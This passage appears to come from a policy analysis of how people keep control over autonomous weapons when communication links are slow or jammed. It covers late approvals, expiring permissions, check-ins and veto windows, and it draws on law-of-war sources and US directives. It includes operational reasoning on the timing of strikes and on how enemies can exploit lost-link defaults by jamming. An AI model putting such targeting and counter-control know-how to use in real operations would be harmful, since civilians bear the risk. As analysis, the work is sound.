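Suppose the picture shows an empty street, and civilians arrive independently of each other at an average rate λ. Divide T into n short slices. The chance that someone arrives in a given slice is about λT/n, so the chance that nobody arrives in any of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The chance of at least one arrival is then

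P = 1 − exp(−λT)

At an illustrative rate of two arrivals an hour, P is about 3 percent after one minute, 28 percent after ten minutes and 86 percent after an hour.

Solving for T gives the longest delay that keeps the chance of an arrival below a chosen level:

T = −ln(1 − P)/λ

With a limit of 5 percent, an approval would last about 92 seconds at two arrivals an hour, about 74 minutes on a track with one passer-by a day, and about three seconds on a street with one a minute. A military that sets the same expiry time for every place will make it far too long or too short in most of them.

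The formula also shows how much the risk differs between a link that opens for six seconds in every minute and one that opens for six minutes in every hour, though both are available 10 percent of the time. Assume a 15-kilobyte picture sent at 50 kilobits per second, an operator who needs 20 seconds, and a flight of one minute to the target. Over the first link, the answer comes back on average about 1.4 minutes after the picture, and the chance of an arrival before impact is about 8 percent. Over the second, the average is about 25 minutes and the chance about 50 percent. (Putting the average delay into the formula would give a higher figure, but some requests go through at once and others wait up to 54 minutes.)

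The model counts arrivals but not departures, so it overstates the chance that someone is there at the moment of impact. If visits vary randomly in length and average five minutes, the chance that a visitor is present after an hour is about 15 percent instead of 86. Other omissions make the model understate the risk. People arrive in groups, as when a school lets out or a bus stops, and the arrival rate changes with the hour. The first picture may have missed someone under a roof. A vehicle can also drive towards a crowd, which puts people at risk even if nobody new arrives. Above all, nobody in a command post is likely to know the arrival rate, λ, for a particular street in a war.

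### Buildings, vehicles and people

The use of a fixed target can change before a late authorization arrives, even though its location does not. On 13 February 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which planners had identified as a command centre, and killed hundreds of civilians who were spending the night there. Checking that the right building stood at the right coordinates would not have revealed that civilians were inside.

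An approval may also rest on information older than the picture. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how, in NATO operations, political leaders pass down approved sets of targets, and staff then analyse, vet and rank individual ones on a list. An operator who answers a request about a listed target relies on that work, and if it is three weeks old, its age may matter more than a ten-minute network delay. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the formal validation of a target can precede the attack by days, weeks or longer, and it does not satisfy the duty to verify the target unless current intelligence supports it. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere.

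A weapon can lose a moving vehicle while it waits for authorization. At 50 kilometres an hour, a truck travels about 830 metres in one minute and 8.3 kilometres in ten. If it could drive in any direction, it might be anywhere in an area of 218 square kilometres after ten minutes. Roads reduce this area, but it still grows with the square of the delay. A late authorization is useful only if the weapon has tracked the truck throughout or can recognize it again.

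The vehicle's legal status can also change. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle counts as a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The status of a tank or a missile launcher is much more stable.

A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers only about 830 metres in ten minutes. Legal status is harder to account for because it can change within seconds, as the ICRC notes. A fighter may surrender at any point after the picture is taken. An expiry time short enough to allow for this would pass before most sparse links could deliver the answer.

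For these reasons the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Its proposal covers weapons whose users do not know which person or object will trigger the strike. Store-and-forward authorization avoids that problem at first, because someone has looked at a particular object. But the ICRC's underlying test is whether a target's legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike, which applies equally to an approval that spends 20 minutes on a relay. A launcher in a field easily meets this test, a pickup truck meets it only for a short time, and a person hardly ever does.

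### What a last look can settle

Before attacking, the weapon can compare its current view with the one the person approved. It can most easily confirm that the same object is still there, either by matching the object's shape, markings and position or by showing that it never lost track of the object. The Harpy, which hunts enemy radars, makes a simple check of this kind. Sari describes it as comparing radar signals with a stored library and breaking off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The signal is good evidence because it also identifies the object as an air-defence radar.

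A pickup truck is harder to identify by camera, since there may be dozens like it nearby. Sari notes that Norway's military manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them. The same precaution makes sense for vehicles. If the drone loses the truck behind a warehouse and finds a similar one on the other side, it cannot simply apply the earlier approval to that one. Otherwise, the person who approved an attack on one truck would have unknowingly approved an attack on any truck that looks like it.

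Software can also look for people near the target and hold fire if it finds any. In the arrival model, a detector that independently spots nine out of ten new arrivals cuts the rate of unnoticed ones to a tenth, so a ten-minute delay carries the same 3 percent risk as a one-minute delay without the detector. This benefit depends on the misses being random. A camera misses nearly everyone inside a building or under trees, however often it looks, so the people it misses are disproportionately those who have taken cover.

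Even a perfect detector could not verify that the attack is still proportionate, because the military advantage may have changed. Destroying a bridge may offer a large advantage while an enemy column is about to cross it and very little once the column has passed, but the bridge looks the same in both cases. Headquarters may know that the column has crossed but cannot update the weapon while the link is down.

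Sari describes three ways to deal with proportionality when a weapon chooses its target after launch. Its operators can make the assessment from its sensor data, which slows the attack. The military can leave the assessment to the software, although nearly everyone agrees that current systems cannot do this. Or the programmers can make the weapon disengage as soon as it detects any risk to civilians or their property, which is less technically demanding but severely limits the weapon's usefulness.

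The last option fits a late authorization best, because a person has already made the proportionality judgment for the scene in the picture and the weapon only has to detect whether that scene has changed. Its software should be able to turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. Most mistakes will then result in a missed attack. The exceptions are changes that the sensors cannot detect, where the expiry time is the only protection.

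### The duty to cancel when there is no link

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the expected civilian harm excessive. It makes no explicit exception for attackers who cannot stop the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, describes the obligation as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend. This matches the customary rule that the ICRC set out in a 2005 study. The customary rule matters for countries such as the United States that have not joined the protocol.

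Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Sari discusses target verification, where the same word appears, and lists the risk to the attacker's own forces and the scarcity of reconnaissance aircraft among the legitimate military considerations.

On a permissive reading, the duty requires nothing more of a commander who has lost the link, because he cannot cancel anything. Horowitz and Scharre point out that humans have been launching projectiles they cannot call back since they first threw rocks, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason.

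A stricter reading depends on what was feasible before the link closed. The commander could have chosen a different weapon, waited for better contact, or sent an approval that expired after two minutes instead of thirty. Boulanin and colleagues support this approach, arguing that if there is a clear risk of circumstances changing after activation, users need to remain able to supervise the weapon and intervene, including by switching it off. They conclude that human supervision seems to be required in all but the most static and predictable settings.

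The stricter reading is more convincing. Under the permissive one, a military could reduce its legal duties by buying worse radios. The artillery comparison also weakens as the delay grows. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of firing, so the gunner's information can still be nearly current. If an approval waits half an hour on a relay, the scene has far more time to change, and the commander knows this when sending it. Still, the stricter reading does not require a working abort channel for every weapon. For example, a late authorization against a radar on an uninhabited hill may be lawful without one.

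The phrase "becomes apparent" is also unclear, because the text does not specify to whom. A drone's camera may record children walking up to a truck while everyone in the command post is looking at a picture from 20 minutes earlier. If the danger has to be apparent to a person, nobody has breached this particular duty, and a military would gain from keeping its operators uninformed. If data in the weapon's memory is enough, the designers have to make sure the weapon acts on it. The first interpretation fits better with the idea that legal duties fall on people. But a commander who knows that the weapon can detect children, and sends it out with that function disabled, would struggle to argue that he took all feasible precautions.

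Lawyers also disagree about how much of the assessment a person can complete in advance. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, meaning the point after which the weapon needs no further human intervention to attack. The ICRC holds that the user must assess every possible strike by then, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. By this reasoning, a person whose authorization may arrive late must consider how the scene could change before it arrives as well as during the weapon's flight.

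Sari argues that nobody can fully fulfill the duty of verification so early if the weapon has yet to find the specific object it will strike, so part of the verification takes place on board. For a late authorization, Sari's argument makes the last look more than a technical safeguard, because that look connects the object the person approved with the object the weapon is about to hit. A careful designer would want both the short expiry times and stable targets that the ICRC's position requires and the reliable last look that Sari's requires. Sari also quotes the ICRC's warning that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions".

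### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

Since 2004, the US Navy has used long-range missiles that can accept instructions after launch. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a range of about 1,600 kilometres and flies at around 880 kilometres an hour, so its longest flights take nearly two hours. Earlier versions flew to the target loaded before launch. A controller can use the Block IV's two-way satellite link to switch it to one of 15 stored alternative targets or send it new coordinates. The missile can also send back a picture from its camera and circle over an area while it waits for instructions.

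People authorize a Tomahawk attack before launch, and later messages can change it. A missile that receives no message continues to its original target, whereas a weapon under store-and-forward authorization holds fire until approval arrives.

Most of the information behind a change of target comes from other sources, such as drones, satellites or troops on the ground. A missile redirected to a target 150 kilometres away takes about ten minutes to get there, and the illustrative model gives a 28 percent chance of a new arrival in that time. The controller can keep checking the target during those minutes if another sensor is watching it and the link to the missile still works. The missile can compare the ground below with stored images to confirm that it has reached the right place, but this doesn't show whether the people there are still the enemy.

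Equipment that gives the military more control over a weapon also gives it more legal responsibility to use that control. If a satellite link lets a controller redirect a missile to open ground or the sea, the military will find it hard to claim that cancelling the attack was not feasible.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many missiles in flight one person could supervise. In a two-screen simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, reassigning them to urgent new targets while handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation, but there was no comparable drop with 12.

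Cummings and Guerlain also measured how much of the time participants were busy. They found that performance fell significantly above about 70 percent, and they proposed this as a threshold for deciding how many operators a military needs. They noted a similar pattern in air traffic control, where controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), an earlier account of the same simulation, describes how the experimenters sent participants questions through a chat window to measure their workload and awareness. Some participants became so absorbed in answering these messages, which were supposed to be the secondary task, that they neglected the missiles. Operators in a store-and-forward scheme would receive requests in much the same form, and those who concentrate on clearing the list may miss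 news that should make them withdraw an approval they have already sent.

The limit of 12 missiles comes from an experiment in which participants mainly had to work out which missile could serve which target. The experiment did not test whether they would notice that a target had become unlawful to attack. That kind of judgment probably takes longer, so an operator making it would reach 70 percent with fewer than 12 missiles. The limit also depends on how often requests arrive, since three missiles that each send a picture every minute are harder to supervise than 12 that need no attention.

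A busy operator makes every answer later. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and decision times that vary around an average, a request waits on average

W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

before the operator starts on it, where s is the average time per decision and ρ the share of time the operator is busy. If a decision takes 20 seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, 47 seconds at 70 percent and three minutes at 90 percent. The real values would depend on the operator and the task. Since the lifetime of the request ended when it reached the command post, the network does not count this delay, so the software has to show the operator how old each picture is and drop requests whose answers can no longer arrive in time.

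## Scheduled check-ins and permissions that expire

In a check-in scheme, a person approves a period of time, perhaps two hours, in which the weapon may select and attack targets by itself. This takes less of the operator's time than approving each target, and the weapon does not have to wait for each approval. The link has to work only once in each period, to renew the permission, so the scheme suits a drone that a relay aircraft passes every hour or so. The drawback is that nobody sees the individual targets before the weapon attacks them.

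### How a permission runs out

A mission under this scheme goes through these steps:

1. Before launch, a person permits the weapon to attack one type of target inside a set area until a set time.
2. The weapon searches the area, attacks what it finds and records each attack.
3. At a planned time it reports its position, its fuel, its remaining munitions and the attacks it has made.
4. A person reads the report and renews the permission, changes it or withdraws it.
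5. If no renewal arrives in time, the weapon follows its default rule, such as flying home.

The renewal needs little more data than the 130-byte authorization for a single target, but the report can be much larger. If the weapon has made four attacks and sends two 15-kilobyte pictures of each, one from before and one from after, the report comes to 120 kilobytes. That takes 19 seconds to send at 50 kilobits per second and almost seven minutes at 2.4. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each picture needs another 2 minutes 40 seconds to review all eight. If the relay is in range for only two minutes, the operator has to answer before seeing every picture or let the permission lapse.

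A permission that expires can stop a weapon that cannot receive orders. If a jammer blocks the operator's commands but not the weapon's transmissions, the operator could watch the weapon make mistakes and be unable to call it off. The weapon would still stop when its permission ran out, because expiry requires no signal.

### Leases in computing

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. A workstation that often reads a file keeps its own copy so that it doesn't have to contact the central server each time. The copy goes out of date when someone changes the file. The server can send out a notice of the change, but a workstation that has lost its connection will not receive it.

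In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed giving a workstation the right to use its copy of a file for a limited time. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. It can use its copy without contacting the server during those ten seconds, but has to check with the server after that. Before changing the file, the server needs the approval of every leaseholder. If one of them doesn't reply, the server waits until that lease expires. It can then change the file without a reply, because that workstation no longer has the right to use the old copy.

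An expiring permission gives a commander the same kind of certainty. If a ceasefire begins at noon and a drone is out of contact, the commander knows the latest time it could attack and can keep his own troops out of the area until then.

A file lease guarantees that the workstation's information stays correct, because the server can delay changes to the file while the lease is running. Nobody can delay changes in a town, so the permission only limits how long the weapon can act on outdated information. Expiry is also more serious for a drone, which may be unable to complete its mission, than for a workstation, which loses a fraction of a second.

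Leases depend on clocks, and Gray and Cheriton warn that a leaseholder whose clock runs slow may go on using rights that have expired. Jammers can deprive a weapon of satellite time, but the weapon doesn't need to know the time of day if the permission states a duration. A quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses only 0.14 seconds in two hours.

Message delay matters much more than clock error. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the usable part of a lease is the time granted, minus the message's travel time and an allowance for clock error. A two-hour permission that spends 25 minutes on a relay should last at most 95 minutes after it arrives. A 20-minute permission sent the same way expires before it arrives. The weapon can calculate the time left if the network records each message's age, as delay-tolerant networks can.

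### Bombers that turned back

The US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, used a default of this kind in the late 1950s. A Soviet attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground, so they had to take off at the first warning, but a radar warning could be false. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had argued for a procedure that would let bombers take off on an uncertain warning without committing them to attack.

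Under the "fail-safe" procedure, which the command later renamed "positive control", the bombers flew towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. They turned back there unless the crew had received and authenticated a coded order to go on. Because the bombers needed an order to go on rather than an order to turn back, a broken radio would take one bomber out of the attack instead of possibly starting a nuclear war.

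An enemy could have turned back the whole force by blocking the order. The command therefore prepared several ways of sending it, and from 1961 kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock in case its headquarters was destroyed. A military whose weapons stop when they receive no signal has to spend more on making sure its signals get through.

Positive control gave no protection against a false order to attack, because the default to restraint ended once a bomber had accepted the order. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an equipment fault sends a false attack order to a group of bombers, and nobody manages to call them back.

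At every check-in, a drone with an expiring permission falls under the same default as the bombers, which is not to attack without authorization. But the drone starts attacking before its first check-in, so the default only limits how many attacks follow, whereas it prevented the bombers' first attack.

### How much can go wrong between check-ins

A simple formula gives the exposure. Suppose a weapon makes r attacks an hour and a share p of them hit something it should not have attacked. If check-ins are T hours apart, the weapon makes rT attacks in between, unless it runs out of its M munitions first. The expected number of wrong attacks between check-ins is therefore at most

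min(M, rT) × p

A drone with four munitions that finds enough targets for three attacks an hour and checks in every two hours will find enough for six attacks between check-ins but can make only four. If 5 percent of attacks are wrong, the expected number of wrong attacks is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, or one wrong attack for every five such flights. The formula gives an upper limit because targets do not appear evenly. If they appear at random, some two-hour periods bring fewer than four, and the average falls to about 0.19.

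| Time between check-ins | Attacks, at most | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 0.05 |
| 40 minutes | 2 | 0.10 |
| 80 minutes | 4 | 0.20 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 0.20 |

This drone typically uses its last munition after 80 minutes, so a first check-in at two hours comes too late to prevent any of its strikes, even when the drone reports on schedule and its permission expires as planned.

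An average of 0.2 wrong attacks per flight can reflect very different risks. If each error is independent of the others, 81 percent of flights have no wrong attack, 17 percent have one, and only about 1 percent have more. If instead a software fault makes the drone mistake tractors for missile launchers on 5 percent of flights, the average is still 0.2, but all four munitions attack the wrong targets on each of those flights. Ten drones running the same software over the same farmland can misdirect 40 munitions before the first check-in at two hours. With check-ins every 20 minutes, the number is about ten, provided the operators recognize the fault and withdraw the permission. Frequent check-ins help most against systematic faults because operators can learn of the fault from the first wrong attack and prevent later ones.

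Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, builds his assessment around such cases. He measures a weapon's "damage potential", the damage it could do after a failure before a person can correct it. This depends on the time to correction (T), the speed of engagements (r) and the number of munitions (M). It also depends on the weapon's reach and on how dangerous each attack is, which the formula leaves out. Scharre adds that militaries must consider all weapons of the same type together, since identical software is likely to contain the same flaws.

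He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operator may be unable to recall it. Each can destroy at most one target, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find a wrong target and can search a much wider area. A reusable drone with several missiles could do even more damage.

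A machine that rarely errs could harm fewer people overall than human operators who err often. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may be less likely to fail than a human-controlled one, but he worries that many autonomous weapons could fail together, while thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The choice between the two kinds of weapon then depends on how much extra weight a military gives to rare disasters. Check-ins make those disasters smaller without lowering p, so they have some value whether or not a military gives rare disasters extra weight.

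Correction also takes longer than the interval T, because someone has to understand the report. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators needed eight minutes to discover one valve was closed and 2 hours 20 minutes to discover another was stuck open, even though they were in the control room the whole time. An operator who gets a few pictures every hour could easily need two reports to notice a fault.

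Designers may let a weapon miss a check-in or two so that brief link failures don't stop it. If the link fails at random at 30 percent of check-ins, a weapon that stops after one miss will needlessly lose its permission that often. Allowing one miss cuts this to 9 percent, and allowing two cuts it to under 3 percent. But a weapon that tolerates n misses can go (n + 1)T without contact, where T is the check-in interval. With 20-minute check-ins and two allowed misses, the drone can operate alone for an hour and make three attacks instead of one. Safety therefore depends on the full hour rather than the interval given in the manual. Jamming makes an hour without contact likely, because a jammer that blocks one check-in will probably block the next.

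### What the weapon does when its permission expires

When a permission expires, the weapon's default rule takes over. An enemy who knows the rule can exploit it by jamming the check-in.

| Default | What the weapon does | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home | Protection, and perhaps the location of the base |
| Loiter | Circles and waits for contact | Protection, and an easy target |
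| Disarm | Keeps flying but cannot attack | Protection, and perhaps an intact weapon |
| Self-destruct | Destroys itself | The loss of the weapon for the price of a radio signal |
| Continue | Goes on attacking | An opponent who cannot call off his own weapon |

Jamming can defeat a weapon that stops when it loses its link, but a weapon that continues is then outside human control. Supporters of letting it continue can argue that this removes the enemy's reason to jam, and it may be acceptable against warships in open sea. Over a populated area, it shifts the risk to civilians. The enemy can also exploit the fact that nobody can correct the weapon, for instance by placing decoys where a strike would kill civilians. The military's own jammers can also cut the link, so the weapon could be left without human control even if the enemy does nothing.

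The defaults that stop the attack also have practical problems. A weapon that returns needs to navigate, and an enemy who jams its control link may also jam or fake its satellite positioning signals. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone largely intact and claimed to have misled its navigation system, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Self-destruction prevents capture, but fragments fall on whatever is below, and a mechanism that fails leaves a live warhead on the ground.

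A designer can combine these options. The weapon can lose its authority to attack when its permission expires, circle for half an hour in case contact returns, and then fly home if it doesn't. If contact did return, the mission would resume and the enemy would have gained only time.

A fixed check-in schedule makes jamming easier. If a drone listens for 30 seconds every two hours, an enemy who knows the times has to transmit for only 0.4 percent of the day, and such short transmissions are hard to locate. The drone can counter this by renewing its permission at every opportunity, much as leaseholders in Gray and Cheriton's system can ask for an extension before the old lease ends. Each contact then restarts the permission's time limit, so the enemy has to jam for the whole period to prevent renewal.

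Frequent reports from a drone can reveal its location. Gray and Cheriton describe another method for files that many workstations use. At regular intervals, the server broadcasts an extension of the workstations' permissions to use these files, leaving out any file that is about to change. A military could broadcast signed renewals in the same way and withdraw a drone's permission by leaving that drone out. The drone would only have to listen, but the person renewing its permission would have no report to read and could act only on information from other sources.

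### What the Pentagon requires

The US rules contain a form of expiry. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023) requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must terminate the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must terminate.

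*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) treats this rule as a classic case of direct human control, but that description fits only a weapon that asks the operator for input. A weapon that stops because nobody answers is following an instruction given before the flight. The directive also sets no maximum time and does not require check-ins, so a commander who intends a drone to search for targets for 24 hours can comply without hearing from it once.

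The 2012 version explicitly addressed lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense required designers to ensure that such a weapon would not select and engage new targets by itself when communications were degraded or lost. It could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected. The clause did not apply to autonomous weapons, which select their own targets even when the link works.

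The policy section of the 2023 version does not include this clause. It requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except for some defensive and non-lethal systems. This requirement also covers weapons with both autonomous and non-autonomous modes, so a drone that asks for approval when its link works but finds and attacks targets on its own when the link fails would normally need that review. Designers also cannot treat jamming as unforeseeable, because the directive's definition of "failure" still lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

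The directive excludes mines, but treaties have for more than a century required some mines to expire. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on land mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days, with a backup that deactivates them within 120 days. States have therefore accepted time limits on weapons that nobody can contact, though a 30-day limit offers little protection to people who walk through the area before the mines expire.

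The American rules may soon change. According to Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Bloomberg also reviewed an unpublished targeting doctrine from April, which envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Checking a system every two hours counts as monitoring, so the protection this offers depends on how often a person checks.

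### What a report can tell a person

A report arrives after the attacks it describes are over. If the attacks were spread evenly over the two hours before the report, anyone hurt in a wrong attack has waited an hour on average for the weapon's own side to learn of it. The operator can still decide whether the weapon should attack again.

Some faults are easy to see. A position outside the permitted area, or pictures showing that the drone had hit four tractors, would be enough to withdraw permission. Ordinary errors are harder to detect from four attacks. Suppose the drone's true error rate has risen from 5 to 20 percent, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage. The chance that all four attacks are correct is then 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. An operator who renews permission after every report without an error would therefore often renew it for a drone whose error rate had quadrupled.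 The drone carries only four munitions, but it would take 59 correct attacks in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below 5 percent.

Information from sources other than the weapon gives the operator a more reliable basis for deciding whether to renew the permission. Headquarters may have learned that refugees are on the road, that friendly troops have moved forward or that negotiators have agreed on a truce. A short message is then enough to withdraw the permission. A check-in can therefore be useful even over a very slow link, if someone at headquarters checks whether the latest news affects the drone's area before renewing.

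Renewing the permission is still a decision about the weapon and the area rather than a target. The person can judge whether the drone has behaved well and whether the original reasons for sending it still hold, but nobody can tell from the report whether the next truck will have children beside it.

### How long a weapon can be left alone

Researchers who study human control of robots have a measure for this problem. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, of Brigham Young University, define *neglect time* as the time a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Together with the time an operator spends on each robot, it gives the number of robots one person can handle:

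number of robots = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If each check-in takes three minutes and a drone can then be left alone for 20, one operator can handle seven drones. With two hours between check-ins, one operator can handle 41. At the 70 percent workload that Cummings and Guerlain proposed as a threshold, those figures drop to five and 28. A military short of operators therefore has a strong incentive to choose long intervals.

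Neglect time gives only an upper limit for T. It is shorter in complicated surroundings, where a robot gets stuck or confused sooner, so a test over an empty range will overestimate it for a town. It also measures only performance at the assigned task, so it would not reflect a truce, after which a drone may find and destroy trucks just as efficiently as before. T therefore also has to be short enough to allow for changes in the scene and the orders.

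When no interval seems acceptable, a military may not field a weapon at all, as happened with the air force's LOCAAS. This small loitering munition could fly out 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, recounts its history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders feared that the risk of unintended attacks would grow with the search area and the length of the mission. A data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have raised costs and added a new vulnerability.

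Work opposes a general duty to supervise weapons in real time. He notes that supervising a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds, would take 40 operators. He also warns that such a duty could push commanders towards unguided weapons that harm more civilians. His objection is sound for weapons that finish within seconds, but it hardly applies to an hourly check-in for a drone that searches for targets all afternoon. In the CNAS paper, he suggests points at which a controller reviews the weapon's status and stops, continues or changes the plan, where this is "feasible and valuable".

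If the commander of the four-munition drone wants somebody to see the result of each attack before the next one, the formula gives a check-in interval of 20 minutes. A link that opens for six minutes in every hour cannot support check-ins that often. The commander can instead let the permission expire after one attack or one hour, whichever comes first. The expected number of wrong attacks per check-in then falls to 0.05, but the drone will also pass up about two of the three targets it finds each hour, which a military under pressure may not accept.

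## Veto channels and the meaning of silence

A veto scheme would let the same drone attack all three targets an hour while giving a person a chance to stop each attack. An engagement goes through these steps:

1. The weapon's software selects a target and sends a notice with a picture, a label and the planned time of the attack.
2. The weapon waits for a set period, the veto window.
3. A person who objects sends a refusal. A person who agrees does nothing.
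4. If no refusal has arrived when the window closes, the weapon attacks.

Engineers call a veto scheme *management by exception*, because the operator has to act only on the exceptions. An approval scheme is *management by consent*. A veto seems well suited to a sparse link because the refusal is a short message.

### What the link has to carry

A refusal needs only the number of the notice it answers and a code that proves it is genuine. Without the code, an enemy could disable the weapon by forging refusals. The refusal can leave out the place, deadline and conditions that a late approval needs, because an old refusal cannot start an attack. Twelve bytes would be enough, and they would take two thirds of a second to send at 144 bits per second, the capacity that remained under the heaviest jamming in the Shannon example.

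The notice of a target must carry the same evidence as a request for approval, because the operator has to judge the target either way. At 144 bits per second, a 15-kilobyte picture takes 14 minutes to send. The veto scheme therefore saves data only in the reply, which takes little time to send anyway. It also saves the operator little work, since deciding whether to object takes as long as deciding whether to approve. A designer could cut the notice to a line of text, such as "truck, 90 percent, 14:05", but the operator would then have nothing to check the label against.

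The veto window also has to be long enough for the link's speed. At 50 kilobits per second, a 30-second window leaves time to send the picture (2.4 seconds) and for the person to judge it for 20 seconds. At 2.4 kilobits per second, the picture takes 50 seconds to send, so the weapon would attack 20 seconds before the person had seen all of it.

Headquarters can issue a general stop order without first receiving notice from a weapon. If it learns of a truce or of refugees on a road, it can send one short message ordering every weapon in the area to cease fire. This is probably the best use of a very narrow channel, but it does not help when the software mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher and nobody at headquarters knows.

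If no refusal arrives, the weapon attacks, and it cannot detect the reason for the silence. The person may have studied the picture and agreed, or may have been busy with another drone. The notice may never have reached the command post, or the refusal may have been lost on the way back.

### Veto on the scale of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of how much a computer does by itself. They were writing about undersea robots, whose operators also work over slow links because radio barely penetrates seawater. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reproduces the scale. Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapts research of this kind into five levels for weapons. Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control,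 a group of academics that wants limits on autonomous weapons. The table roughly matches the two scales.

| Sheridan and Verplank | What the computer does | Sharkey's level | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | 1 | Ideal |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a few | 2 | Acceptable with time to deliberate |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option, and at level 5 carries it out if the person approves | 3 | Unacceptable |
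| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | 4 | Unacceptable |
| 7–10 | Acts by itself and tells the person afterwards, on request, if it chooses, or never | 5 | Unacceptable |

On the ten-level scale, a weapon that needs a person's approval to attack is at level 5, and one that attacks unless a person vetoes it is at level 6. If the link is lost, the first weapon stops, but the second can still attack. The second is then at level 7 or above, because the person learns of an attack only afterwards. If its reports are also lost, it is in practice at level 10 until the link returns. A weapon's level therefore depends on the state of its link as well as on its design.

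Sharkey bases his case against a short veto on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Deliberation takes attention and memory, and when time pressure disrupts it, automatic thinking takes over. People then settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene without noticing the ambiguity. They invent causes and intentions, and so can mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. They tend to accept whatever a computer suggests. They also ignore evidence that is out of view, so a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy if they haven't seen the wolf hunting his goats. Under a veto, each of these habits makes people more likely to let the attack go ahead.

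He also makes a legal argument. The law of armed conflict presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, but in a veto scheme, an operator who is still in doubt when the window closes has in effect permitted the attack.

The psychological argument depends on the length of the window, since an operator with ten minutes to veto can deliberate better than one with five seconds to approve. Sharkey also rejects ordinary approval, because experiments have found that people accept wrong recommendations, and he would presumably reject the two clicks in the CODE video. The legal argument applies to a veto window of any length.

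Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use a slightly modified version of the same five levels but reject a single rule for all weapons. They would require the two highest levels of human control by default and let states agree on exceptions. One possible exception is a veto for systems that protect occupied sites or vehicles, such as the American Phalanx gun, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS. Such a system fires at a missile with nobody inside it, and waiting for approval can take too long. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, so it hits if the operator needs 20 seconds to approve the defence.

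This reply is convincing for these weapons, but it does little to justify a veto over a sparse link. The operators of a ship's gun are aboard the ship, and their order to stop travels through a cable. A drone that searches for trucks over farmland has targets with people inside, and its radio may fail. There is usually no incoming missile that will hit someone if the drone waits.

### The same link under both rules

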